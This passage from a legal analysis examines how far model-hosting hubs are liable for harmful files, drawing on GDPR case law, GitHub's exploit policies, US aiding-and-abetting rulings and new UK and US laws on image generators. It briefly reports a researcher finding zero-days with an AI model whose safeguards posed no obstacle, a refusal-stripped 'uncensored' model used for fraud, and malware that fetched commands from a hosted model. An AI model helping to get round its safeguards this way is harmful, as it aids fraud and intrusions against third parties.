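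In *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), the court based its answer on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Under the GDPR, a company that helps to decide why and how personal data are used is a "controller" and must be able to show that the use is lawful. The court held that Russmedia was a joint controller with the advertiser because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, decided how to organise and present them, claimed wide rights over them in its terms and let people post anonymously.

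As a controller, Russmedia had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, before publishing them. It also had to check whether the advertiser was the person the data described. If not, it had to refuse the advertisement unless that person had explicitly consented or another exception applied. Russmedia could not use the safe harbour for hosts as a defence if it breached these duties.

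File A comes close to those facts. The adapter and the previews relate to an identifiable woman, and the court said that false claims about someone's sex life are still sensitive data. The previews make the sensitivity obvious. If the uploader had posted the same adapter with ordinary portraits, it would still involve her personal data, but a hub could argue that nothing revealed her sex life, so it had no duty to check first.

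Whether a hub is a controller is less certain. Hubs categorise, rank and present models, and earn money from their sites. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that the court seems to list its reasons as alternatives, so a hub might not need to match Russmedia in every respect. Hugging Face's terms make uploaders "solely responsible" for what they post, according to ConductAtlas' *User Content Responsibility and Indemnification*. That clause wouldn't settle the matter, since the court said that an operator can't escape responsibility merely because someone else wrote the content.

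A hub could also argue that the ruling does not cover it. The ruling applies where the operator knows or should know that users are likely to post sensitive data, and most of Hugging Face's models have nothing to do with a particular person. Keller thinks this argument is plausible for sites about impersonal subjects. Civitai would have difficulty making it, and it became harder for Hugging Face to make after 404 Media reported on the models that users had moved there from Civitai. Keller also points out that a platform can find the worst material only by checking a much larger share of what people upload.

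Another argument is that the court interpreted the directive of 2000, which excluded data protection questions, whereas the DSA says only that it is "without prejudice" to the GDPR. Linklaters' *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms* expects courts to reach the same result under the new wording, while Woods considers the point unclear. The court may also be willing to refine its position, since it heard little from the other side. According to Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe’s Rules for Online Speech*, Russmedia didn't file a brief. Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI (2026), says the duty must be balanced against the fundamental rights involved and the effort required.

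If the ruling covers hubs, the woman in file A would be in a far stronger position than under the DSA alone. The GDPR lets people claim compensation from a controller that has used their data unlawfully, so her claim could begin on the day the page appeared, even if she hadn't found it yet. The uploader would be worse off, because Keller sees strong arguments that platforms acting under the GDPR no longer have to notify users of removals or let them appeal.

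The court also said that operators must try to stop other sites from copying sensitive advertisements, although a leak doesn't by itself prove that they did too little. A classified-advertising site can make copying harder and still show its advertisements, but a hub can't do the same with a downloadable adapter, because people have to copy the file to use it. The hub could instead run the adapter only on its own machines, or restrict downloads to people the woman had approved. Without her consent, it would have to refuse the file.

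## GitHub's disputes over exploit code and other dual-use software

The pensioner's bank could do almost nothing about file B through complaint procedures, because the model has legitimate uses and no general law forbids it. GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft bought in 2018, has had the same problem for years with software for attacking computers. Security staff use such software to test their own systems, and criminals use it to break into other people's.

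None of the disputes below produced a judgment on GitHub's liability, so they don't establish what the law requires of a model hub. They are useful because GitHub had to write workable rules for dual-use files, and because it acted quite differently when it feared legal consequences than when it was free to choose.

### The Exchange exploit of March 2021

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released patches for ProxyLogon, a group of flaws in its Exchange email software that let intruders take over a server without a password. Hackers linked to the Chinese state were already exploiting the flaws. About a week later, the researcher Nguyen Jang worked backwards from the patches to write a proof of concept, a program that demonstrates an attack. He posted it on GitHub as a "gist", a standalone snippet. The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021) reported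 that the gist disappeared six hours later and attributed the removal to Microsoft's security team. GitHub described the decision as its own. According to CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, it told reporters that the gist broke its policy because attackers were actively exploiting the flaw.

The case for removal rested on timing. Microsoft counted just over 100,000 unpatched Exchange servers on 9 March and about 82,000 three days later, so even a short delay could spare thousands of organisations. Analysts feared that ordinary criminals would soon follow the state hackers, and working code is most useful to people who couldn't have written it themselves. Some small organisations also lacked the staff to patch quickly.

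Jang replied that his code would prompt organisations to patch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, also argued that a public exploit can be the incentive they need to do so. *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, published by the security company Tenable, added that defenders had to study the code to detect attacks, and that removing it hurt defenders while attackers passed it around on underground forums.

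Tenable's argument is weaker than it seems because copies of Jang's code stayed on a public archive site, where defenders could find them as easily as attackers could. The removal must have slowed both groups a little, and the important question is which group the delay hurt more. Neither side of the dispute had figures on how many attackers used the code or how many defenders went without it.

Some researchers suspected that GitHub had acted only because the target was a Microsoft product. Others pointed out that GitHub had also removed exploits for other companies' software, SecurityWeek reported. GitHub later let Jang and others upload the code again, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because Microsoft owned GitHub. Hugging Face may draw similar suspicion if its sale to Nvidia goes through, because Nvidia publishes its own models.

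### The rule GitHub settled on

In late April GitHub published a draft policy and asked for comments. Its chief security officer, Hanley (2021), distinguished "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code in support of security research" in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*. At-rest code is code that people can read and download but that isn't attacking anyone from GitHub's servers.

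The draft's wording didn't keep to that line. It banned exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm", and most commenters objected. Robert Graham of Errata Security said that hackers' tools already downloaded his code automatically, so he was technically breaking the new rule without having changed anything. Jason Lang of TrustedSec, a security consultancy, warned that some people might consider all of Metasploit harmful. Metasploit is a large collection of exploits that companies use to test their own systems. Both problems arose because a file's status under the draft depended on what strangers did with it, so the most widely used research tools would have been the most likely to break the rule.

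GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the final version of the policy in June. The policy bars people from using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm", such as downtime or data loss. It expressly permits dual-use research, and GitHub presumes that the people posting it mean well.

Under this rule, GitHub's own part in the attack matters more than the file's history. If a program on a victim's computer fetches its next component from a GitHub page, GitHub is helping to deliver the attack and can interrupt it by blocking the page. But blocking the page won't stop a criminal who has already downloaded the code and runs it from his own machine.

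The rule has an exception for code with legitimate uses. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict the specific copy that attackers are using the site to distribute. It normally does this by requiring a login to view the file, which would stop most malware from fetching it automatically. GitHub removes the copy completely only as a last resort, when it can't require a login, and gives a gist as an example. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and the owner can appeal.

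Under these terms, GitHub would probably have left Jang's gist up. A mass attack was under way, but nobody reported that the attackers were downloading his code from GitHub during the break-ins. Tenable wanted GitHub to give up all power to restrict dual-use code. That goes too far, because GitHub would then have to knowingly keep serving files to infected computers.

GitHub applies a different presumption to npm, a registry it also owns, from which programs automatically fetch the components they need. It says people use npm mainly to install and run code, "and not for research". A model hub is harder to classify because people use it for both. A researcher can read a model's page on Hugging Face, and an application can load that model's weights from the same site each time it starts. A hub that adopted GitHub's rule would have to decide whether to presume research, and that presumption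 is weakest for files that programs install automatically.

### Unpatched flaws in 2026

In June 2026, the clause on attacks in GitHub's acceptable use policy still matched the September 2021 version. But while Jang had published an exploit after Microsoft released a patch, two disputes in 2026 concerned exploits for zero-days, flaws that become public before a patch exists.

In the first dispute, a researcher called Nightmare Eclipse published exploits for six Windows flaws over about six weeks in April and May. One opened drives encrypted with BitLocker, the Windows feature that protects data on stolen computers. Attackers were soon using three of the six. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* reported that GitHub closed the researcher's account without giving a reason. The code moved to GitLab, a rival site, which also blocked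 the new account, according to Security Affairs (2026).

This ban seems inconsistent with GitHub's rule, which calls for temporary limits on a specific file and a login requirement before removal, though GitHub may have relied on another of its policies. GitHub gave no reason, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was protecting the public or its owner.

Microsoft then made the dispute worse by writing in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that releasing such code is "never justifiable". It also said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers took that as a threat, and on 1 June Microsoft said it had no intention of pursuing people for publishing research, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* (2026). US prosecutors have never charged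 a researcher under the main hacking statute solely for publishing a proof of concept, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research law.

Legal threats can also leave the public less safe. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's programme of rewards for reporting flaws, warned that threats lead researchers to say nothing, which she considers "far worse" than publishing too early (quoted in The Record's *Microsoft calls zero day releases never justifiable as researcher threatens more*). *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) cites a US government survey in which 60% of researchers named legal action as a reason they might not work with a software maker. These fears may differ from what researchers did, and 92% said they had taken part in some form of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers warn the maker before they publish.

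The second dispute began on 27 June, when a researcher using the name "bikini" posted an archive called Exploitarium. It soon held more than 30 exploits for open-source programs, and bikini hadn't warned the programs' maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Behind 'Exploitarium' Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* (2026) reports that bikini used an OpenAI model to search for the flaws, checked the results by hand and had no trouble with the model's safeguards.

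GitHub seems to have been unsure what to do with the archive. The company suspended it twice in one weekend, according to Risky Business' *Researcher drops giant cache of zero-day exploits* (2026), and SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026) described it as removed on 30 June. But in July, an analysis by the security company LevelBlue, *Exploitarium* (2026), found the archive online and still growing, with 204 files on 35 projects.

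The most serious exploit targeted libssh2, a component of many other programs. An analyst told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers were using the exploit, while LevelBlue treated such claims as unverified. Another researcher had already reported the same flaw through the usual channels, so deleting bikini's copy wouldn't have kept the flaw secret. Security staff dismissed some of the other exploits as trivial.

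Outsiders took days to sort the serious flaws from the trivial ones, and sorting will take longer as AI finds more. Risky Business expects more releases like this one, because AI tools give researchers more findings than they have the patience to report. GitHub wrote its exception for rare cases that staff could discuss with a project's owner, so it may not work as well for a stream of archives like bikini's.

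A busier moderation system also makes more mistakes with harmless material. Indicator's *GitHub restricting accounts with OSINT and dark web resources* describes how GitHub hid a research-tool company's profile while the company's founder was adding links to a page he called "just a list of resources".

### youtube-dl and the anti-circumvention rule

GitHub had less freedom when a complainant could cite a statute. On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) demanded that it remove youtube-dl, a program that saves copies of online videos. The RIAA relied on Section 1201 of American copyright law, the anti-circumvention rule that courts had also applied to Corley's DVD program.

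Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act matters to hubs because it makes people liable for supplying a tool. It forbids anyone to offer the public a tool for breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. The ban covers a tool if it is designed mainly for that purpose, if it has little other commercially significant use, or if its supplier markets it for that purpose. A court can award up to $2,500 for each device or offer, and the claimant doesn't have to show that any user copied a work unlawfully.

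The law allows breaking some digital locks under exemptions that the US Copyright Office recommends every three years. *Policy Pulse* notes that the current exemption for security research runs until October 2027. These exemptions protect the person who breaks the lock, but not someone who supplies the tool.

GitHub took down youtube-dl after the RIAA complained. The RIAA's best evidence was the program's automated tests, which used music videos by well-known artists. The EFF, acting for the developers, replied that youtube-dl didn't bypass any copy protection because it followed the instructions YouTube sends to every visitor, as a browser does. Journalists and archivists also used the program to save videos that might disappear.

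The developers replaced the tests, and GitHub restored the project on 16 November. GitHub promised to have lawyers and technical experts review future claims under Section 1201, and to leave a project online if the claim was ambiguous. It also set up a $1 million fund to help developers defend themselves.

The change to youtube-dl's tests removed evidence of its intended use, but the restored software could still do everything it could do before. The uploader of file B could similarly delete the word "uncensored" from the page without changing what the file can do, so a rule that relies on labels will mostly catch people who are careless or who need the label to attract users.

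### DeepNude, faceswap and Tornado Cash

GitHub was stricter with DeepNude, a 2019 program whose only function was to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, which the women were unlikely to want. Its maker withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but other people posted copies on GitHub, which removed them under its ban on sexually obscene content.

Faceswap, a program that replaces one person's face with another's in video, had legitimate uses in film and satire, and its developers told users not to make pornography with it. GitHub kept it online but required people to log in to see it, which kept out casual visitors but not anyone willing to create an account.

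GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) turned that contrast into a general rule. The proposal would ban projects that "are designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" making sexual images without consent or spreading disinformation. GitHub compared this to its malware policy, which allows dual-use research. But unlike the malware rule, which applies once GitHub is helping an attack, the proposed rule applies as soon as a project's purpose is clear, even if nobody has used it.

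The wording is also so broad that a research paper's code might "suggest" a misuse by warning against it. GitHub promised to distinguish harmful projects from general ones and to respond in proportion, but the text doesn't require this, so it depends on GitHub's staff.

GitHub acted fastest when the government was involved. Tornado Cash is software that pools cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't easily tell who is withdrawing money. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, saying people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, some of it for North Korean hackers. GitHub almost immediately removed the code and suspended several developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted copies because he used the code in teaching.

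In September the Treasury explained that the sanctions didn't stop Americans from copying the code or putting it online, and GitHub restored it. GitHub had removed code it could lawfully host because a mistake about sanctions can be very expensive, while it lost almost nothing by being too careful. It hadn't applied its distinction between research and live attacks, or tried requiring a login first. A hub that feared liability for file C might do the same.

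### The rules applied to files A, B and C

GitHub's decisions depend on what a file is for, whether attackers are using it now, whether they are delivering the attack through GitHub itself, and whether a milder step than removal would be enough.

File A's sexual previews show the adapter's purpose, and that purpose alone would put it in breach of the proposed media rule on the day it appeared. GitHub's general policy also bars content that violates someone's privacy or right of publicity. A login requirement wouldn't help the woman much, since anyone looking for sexual pictures of her would probably log in. If the uploader left out the previews and called the file "Test model", GitHub would have no evidence of its purpose until she or somebody else complained.

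File B looks more like an exploit posted for research. Its page doesn't mention a crime, and GitHub presumes good intentions. The fraud against the pensioner wouldn't trigger the rule on attacks either, because GitHub defines technical harm as overused resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss, which doesn't cover stolen savings. Its general policy separately prohibits fraudulent content and phishing, but the fraudster wrote his messages elsewhere, with his own copy of the model. A hub could reasonably ask people to log in before downloading file B, though a determined fraudster would use a false name.

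The attack with file C caused technical harm, because the hospital's computers stopped working. The model would still stay online under GitHub's rule, because it had legitimate uses before the attack and one intrusion isn't widespread abuse. Deleting the model from the hub also couldn't have stopped the attacker, because he was running it on his own machine.

That would change if the attack ran through the hub. Malware called LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency team described in July 2025, sent requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face's hosted service and ran the commands it returned. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an ordinary general-purpose model much like file C. In such a case, the hub can block the accounts sending the requests and leave the weights available to everyone else.

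If a court turned these rules into a standard of care, the hub would be liable for file A once the file's purpose was apparent. It would be liable for files B and C only if it kept serving them for use in an attack after learning of the attack. This standard is much less demanding than a duty to predict misuse, and GitHub has shown that a large site can follow a similar one. In most cases, it would leave the pensioner and the hospital without a claim.

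### Where models differ from exploits

An exploit loses much of its value once people install the patch, so temporary restrictions make sense. If GitHub hides an exploit for two weeks, thousands of servers may be safe by the time it returns. A hospital can patch the hole that file C found, but nobody can remove file C's ability to find others, especially from copies that people have already downloaded. A hub that restricted the model would therefore have no obvious date to lift the restriction. Restricting the model could still give defenders time to search their own systems with it, but that is a reason to release a model in stages, and a restriction does little once the weights are out.

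An expert can also read exploit code to see which program it attacks and often how severe the attack is, as analysts did when they sorted bikini's archive. A moderator can't learn this by reading a model's weights, so a hub that copied GitHub's rules would depend more on the uploader's description, which GitHub's experience shows is easy to change.

The research argument is weaker for models than for exploit code, but it still applies in some cases. To detect an attack, defenders usually need to see the exact exploit. One analyst used bikini's archive to write 44 rules for spotting intrusions and published them on GitHub. No defender needs file A, and a hospital that wants to test its defences against AI can use any model about as capable as file C. Someone studying how people strip refusals out of models does need examples like file B, but may not need every copy and could apply for access.

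Publishing an exploit also puts pressure on somebody who can fix the flaw. Jang and bikini both said their releases would speed up patching, which is at least plausible when the maker has been slow. An uncensored copy of an open model may embarrass its developer into training the next version differently, but it can't get the version the fraudster is using repaired.

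## Knowing assistance and tools built for abuse

GitHub can remove a file because of its purpose, even if nobody has used it. But a woman who sues a hub for helping a wrongdoer has to prove that somebody wronged her and that the hub knowingly helped him do it. Legislators in Britain and several American states have recently tried banning the supply of certain tools altogether instead.

### General awareness and knowing help

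Aiding and abetting means deliberately helping someone commit a crime or a civil wrong. American courts developed a separate version for copyright, called contributory infringement. One way to commit it is inducement, or actively encouraging people to infringe. In a 2005 case about the file-sharing program Grokster, summarised on Open Casebook, the Supreme Court held that a distributor is liable if it promotes its product for infringement through "clear expression or other affirmative steps", even if the product has lawful uses.

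A company doesn't aid a wrong merely by knowing that some of its customers are wrongdoers. Civitai's managers had this general awareness, since they could read in the press that people were using likeness adapters to make sexual pictures. If a user told a hub's support staff that he wanted sexual pictures of the woman in file A, and they explained which settings to use, they would be knowingly helping with a particular wrong. Most disputes fall between these examples, and three Supreme Court decisions since 2023 have favoured the defendants.

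Section 230 may stop a civil claim against an American hub before a court considers any of this. The three decisions matter most where that immunity is missing or doubtful, as in copyright cases, federal prosecutions and claims over images generated on the hub's own servers.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a US law that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. The family said the companies knew that ISIS used their sites to recruit and raise money, and that they recommended ISIS posts to interested users and removed too few of them.

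According to the Court's official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family had to show that somebody committed a wrong, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in unlawful activity, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself. The justices accepted that the family had alleged the first two elements but unanimously rejected the claim on the third. The companies had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else, their algorithms treated its posts like any others, and nobody alleged that the gunman had planned the attack on their sites. The Court called this "passive nonfeasance", a failure to act, for which a claimant needs especially strong evidence of both help and intent.

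A hub that stores files B and C on the same terms as millions of other files can rely on this reasoning. The Court added that the companies' inaction wouldn't have counted as assistance even if they'd had a duty to remove the material. So if a hub missed the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline, the FTC could seek penalties, but the delay alone wouldn't make the hub an accomplice.

The woman in file A could point out that the link between service and harm is much closer in her case. The gunman didn't need Twitter to attack the nightclub, but someone who makes sexual pictures with file A needs that file. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the decision "narrow in important respects" (Akerman, *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS*), so lower courts have some room to rule differently on different facts.

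### Smith & Wesson v. Mexico

The Mexican government sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that as many as 90% of the guns recovered at its crime scenes came from the United States. Because a federal law shields gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, Mexico argued that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun shops. It said they kept supplying shops they knew sold to traffickers, refused to impose controls such as a ban on bulk sales, and designed guns to appeal to drug cartels, including a pistol with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

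On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. According to the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), Mexico hadn't identified a specific illegal sale that the manufacturers had aided, or named the shops responsible. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, and Mexico gave no good reason to think the manufacturers knew what individual shops were doing. Failing to police those shops was again passive nonfeasance. The guns that cartels liked also appealed to many law-abiding buyers.

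The Court contrasted this with an older case in which a pharmacy had supplied a doctor who was breaking narcotics law. The pharmacy was liable because it knew its customer and "actively stimulated" his unusually large purchases. The comparison suggests that a seller can be liable for encouraging a known wrongdoer to buy more, but may not be liable for just continuing to sell to him on ordinary terms.

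The pensioner who was cheated with file B would face much the same difficulty as Mexico did in its case against the gun makers. The "uncensored" label attracts fraudsters, but it also attracts researchers and people who are tired of needless refusals. But a hub can't rely on every part of the gun makers' defence, because it delivers files directly to the people who download them. The hub is further removed from the fraud if a repackager copied file B to another site and the fraudster downloaded it there.

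### Cox v. Sony

Sony and other record companies sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a monitoring firm had sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections used to share music illegally. Sony stressed that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement reported to it. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

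The Supreme Court reversed the remaining finding of liability on 25 March 2026. According to FindLaw's copy of the ruling, a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider induced infringement or that it offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough. A guest post on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog predicts that defendants will try to extend the ruling to trademark law.

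The decision also weakens the copyright notice system. A hub that ignores the publisher's notice about the novel in file D can still lose its safe harbour, but the publisher must then prove that the hub is liable for infringement. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, objected that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete. The publisher could still accuse the hub of infringing directly, because a hub stores and delivers the file, whereas Cox only carried data. It could also allege vicarious liability, but it would have to show that the hub profited directly from an infringement it could supervise. The Court didn't decide either point.

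Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but her reasoning would help a hub less. She would have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, and she noted that courts can infer intent when someone acts despite being substantially certain of the result. Her example was a person who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot someone. Cox wasn't in that position because a notice identified only an internet connection, which a whole household or a university might share. A hub that receives a complaint about a file knows which file to delete, although it may not know who will download it next.

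The majority's test depends on what counts as the "service". A hub as a whole has many lawful uses and would pass easily. A court that considered file A alone would find almost no use for it except making pictures of one woman, and the sexual previews would show that those pictures were sexual. The Court had no reason to decide how broadly to define the service, because Cox sold every subscriber the same general internet connection.

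### A hub that stores, ranks or pays for file A

If a hub only stores file A and nobody has complained, its staff know at most that people abuse some likeness adapters. The woman therefore can't show that the hub knowingly helped someone wrong her. After she complains, the staff know about the file, its obvious use and the victim. If they leave it online, they can be nearly certain that somebody will use it to make sexual pictures of her. None of the claimants in the three Supreme Court cases had evidence that specific.

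The better view is that the hub acts each time it delivers the adapter to another person, and that supplying a file with so few other uses is strong evidence of intent. A cautious court might still describe leaving the file online as a failure to act. The woman must also identify a wrong that the hub helped someone commit. The uploader's sexual previews are the easiest to prove. Making pictures on one's own computer and showing them to nobody may not be illegal everywhere, and she may never find out that the pictures exist.

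The hub's ranking of file A by downloads probably adds little to the woman's case, because the Supreme Court in *Taamneh* treated recommendation algorithms as part of a site's ordinary infrastructure. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* criticises that part of the decision, and ranking does help people find files they hadn't known to look for. But lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court. She would have better evidence if an employee had looked at the page and chosen to feature it, because the hub would then be treating file A differently from other files.

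Payment could matter even more. The Alassaf family also alleged that Google reviewed ISIS videos and shared advertising revenue with the people who posted them. The Court rejected this claim because the family hadn't said how much Google paid, how many accounts it approved or what the videos contained. A hub's records might supply those details for file A. If they showed that staff saw the previews, approved the adapter for rewards and then offered the uploader a bonus for more downloads, the hub would look a lot like the pharmacy that encouraged its customer's purchases.

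The same conduct would matter less with file B, because a hub that features an uncensored model may be promoting it to its many lawful users. The pensioner would need evidence that staff had advertised it for fraud or knowingly helped the man who cheated her. The hospital attacked with file C would have almost no case for knowing assistance, because the hub's staff knew nothing about the attacker and featuring a popular general-purpose model doesn't encourage anyone to attack a hospital.

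### Britain's offences for image generators

In England and Wales, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or making them easier to create. It also bans possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The British government proposed the offence in 2025 for tools that generate such images. "Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so prosecutors wouldn't have to argue that weights are themselves images.

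The maximum penalty is five years in prison. A company can commit the offence, and so can a director or manager who consented to what it did. A person accused of possessing or supplying a generator can avoid conviction by proving that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person knew.

Internet hosts get more protection. A hub doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was when it was uploaded and removes it promptly after finding out. Having some reason to be suspicious doesn't count as knowing, though a court might treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. The exemption covers storage, so a hub that ran the model for users would have difficulty relying on it. It also doesn't apply if the uploader was acting under the hub's authority or control.

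The government's legislation website lists Section 72 as not yet in force. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which covers "nudify" tools like DeepNude, came into force on 29 June 2026. It criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a generator of fake intimate pictures, but not possessing one. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

Under Section 99, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would say the supplier was offering the thing for use as a generator of intimate images. They don't have to prove what the supplier intended. The supplier has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people using it without the depicted person's consent. Hosts have the same exemption for storage as under Section 72.

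File A's uploader would probably be guilty, since he posted sexual previews next to an adapter of a named woman. The hub would not be liable until it knew what the file was, usually when the woman complained. It would then have to remove the adapter as well as the previews, whereas the American Take It Down Act probably requires it to remove only the previews.

It is less clear how far these offences reach foreign hubs. Both apply to conduct abroad by British nationals and by companies formed under British law. An American company would argue that it supplied file A from servers in the United States, and prosecutors would reply that it supplied the file to someone in England.

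The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women is less useful against someone who only supplies a tool. The offence described earlier covers people who publish fabricated sexual pictures, so it wouldn't by itself apply to a hub that deleted the previews but kept the adapter.

### American laws on nudify services

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) lets a person shown in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" its creation and publication. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, so it is easier to prove than the intent the Supreme Court looked for. An analysis for the Legislature lists hosting providers, payment processors and promoters among the intended targets, because the people who run deepfake services are often anonymous or abroad.

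The law also makes it easier to prove a case against companies that keep a "deepfake pornography service" running, meaning one whose primary purpose is to create such material. If a victim or public prosecutor sends one of these companies sufficient evidence and it doesn't stop within 30 days, a court presumes that the company broke the law. A victim can recover up to $50,000 without proving a financial loss, or up to $250,000 if the company acted with malice.

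A hub like Hugging Face isn't a deepfake pornography service, since its primary purpose is much broader. But if a nudify website loaded an adapter from the hub each time a customer used the site, the hub would be helping to keep the site running. If the site had its own copy, cutting off access to the hub would not affect it. A hub with no notice avoids the presumption, although a victim could still try to prove that the hub was reckless.

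California's legislators also excluded anything that Section 230 protects, so an American hub that only stores other people's files will probably have a strong defence even after the 30 days. The law is more likely to affect payment companies, and hubs that generate the pictures themselves.

Minnesota went further, becoming the first state to ban nudification tools outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026), after Texas and California passed laws aimed at the people who operate them. The ban took effect on 1 August 2026 and applies to anyone who owns or controls a covered website or application, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act prohibiting access to nudification technology*. FOX 9's *Nudification becomes illegal for websites, apps in Minnesota on Aug. 1* (2026) reports that the law also prohibits advertising the tools.

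The Minnesota House Research Department (2026) puts the penalty at up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and says victims can sue for up to three times their actual losses. Liability doesn't seem to require a prior complaint or proof that the owner knew about a particular misuse. That would make Minnesota's law the harshest for a hub that had no notice of misuse, if the hub's download page counts as a covered service.

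An exception for tools that require technical skill from the user may help hubs. Someone who downloads file A has to install other software, load a base model and write a prompt. A hub that lets people run the adapter with one click removes most of that work and probably loses the exception. Hubs could also rely on Section 230 or the First Amendment. Elon Musk's xAI has sued on First Amendment grounds, but the law took effect, as MPR News' *Despite lawsuit, Minnesota's nudification law is in effect* (2026) reported in August.

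Utah's law, which takes effect in January 2027, treats generation and hosting separately. The Better Utah Institute explains that AI "generation services" may not create and distribute sexual fakes of a real person without that person's verified consent, though a service can gain protection by adopting the safeguards the law requires. Platforms that host the pictures must remove them within 48 hours of a valid complaint, so a host with no notice isn't in breach. Like the Take It Down Act's removal duty, this duty may not cover the adapter.

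### What "designed for" means

These laws all depend in some way on what a tool is for, but their tests differ. The test under Section 72 is what someone made or adapted the thing to do. Under Section 99, it is how the supply would appear to a reasonable person. California's definition depends on a service's primary purpose, and the test under *Cox* is whether the service has substantial lawful uses.

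File A meets nearly any version of the test. Its uploader built it to reproduce one woman's face and advertised it with sexual pictures, which show what he expected people to make with it. People might also use it to make innocent portraits, but she hasn't agreed to those either.

File B is harder to classify. Its maker deliberately removed the refusals, so one could say he adapted the model to help with requests its developer considered harmful. But he didn't adapt it for fraud in particular, and most of what people ask it may be lawful. That distinction matters under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, which already makes it a crime to supply a program or data knowing that it was designed or adapted for use in fraud. The Act would cover a model sold for writing fake bank messages, but probably not one labelled "uncensored".

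File C falls outside the test because its developer built it for general use. The hospital would get nothing under a "designed for" rule, however badly the attack harmed its patients. This limits what the rule can achieve, but the rule also lets a hub carry general-purpose models without predicting every crime someone might commit with them.

One objection is that uploaders can disguise a tool's purpose, as the people who moved Civitai's adapters to Hugging Face did. If file A's uploader deleted the previews, a court could still consider other evidence, such as captions stored inside the file, the trigger word, and what he wrote about the file elsewhere. Disguise also makes a file harder for strangers to find, although that won't hinder a group that shares links privately. The bigger problem is that a hub won't know what a well-disguised file is for, so the British exemption will usually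 protect the hub until somebody complains.

Another objection is that general models can make the same kind of images. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the pictures from general image models were almost as harmful as those from specialised ones. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1705* (2026), people used the general-purpose chatbot Grok to make about 3 million fake sexualised images of women and girls in 11 days, an estimated 23,000 of which depicted children. Users don't need an adapter like file A if a general model can edit an ordinary photograph of the woman.

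Supporters can answer that banning purpose-built tools still removes one of the easier ways to abuse someone, particularly where general models refuse such requests. But given the Grok figures, such a ban can't be the main protection. Companies that run general models also need to stop their customers from making these pictures.

In March 2026, members of the House of Lords debated a broader duty of that kind. An amendment recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026) would have required online services, including generative AI models, to assess the risk that people would use them to create child abuse images. A service that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to the authorities. Section 72 as enacted contains no such duty. The proposed duty would have suited a company that runs a model better than a hub that only stores one.

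Researchers need to examine the same tools that abusers use. Section 72 has defences for work to prevent or detect crime and for the regulator Ofcom, but no general defence for research. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers will be able to authorise organisations to possess generators for testing. A university group that downloaded suspicious adapters without that permission would have to prove that it was working to prevent crime.

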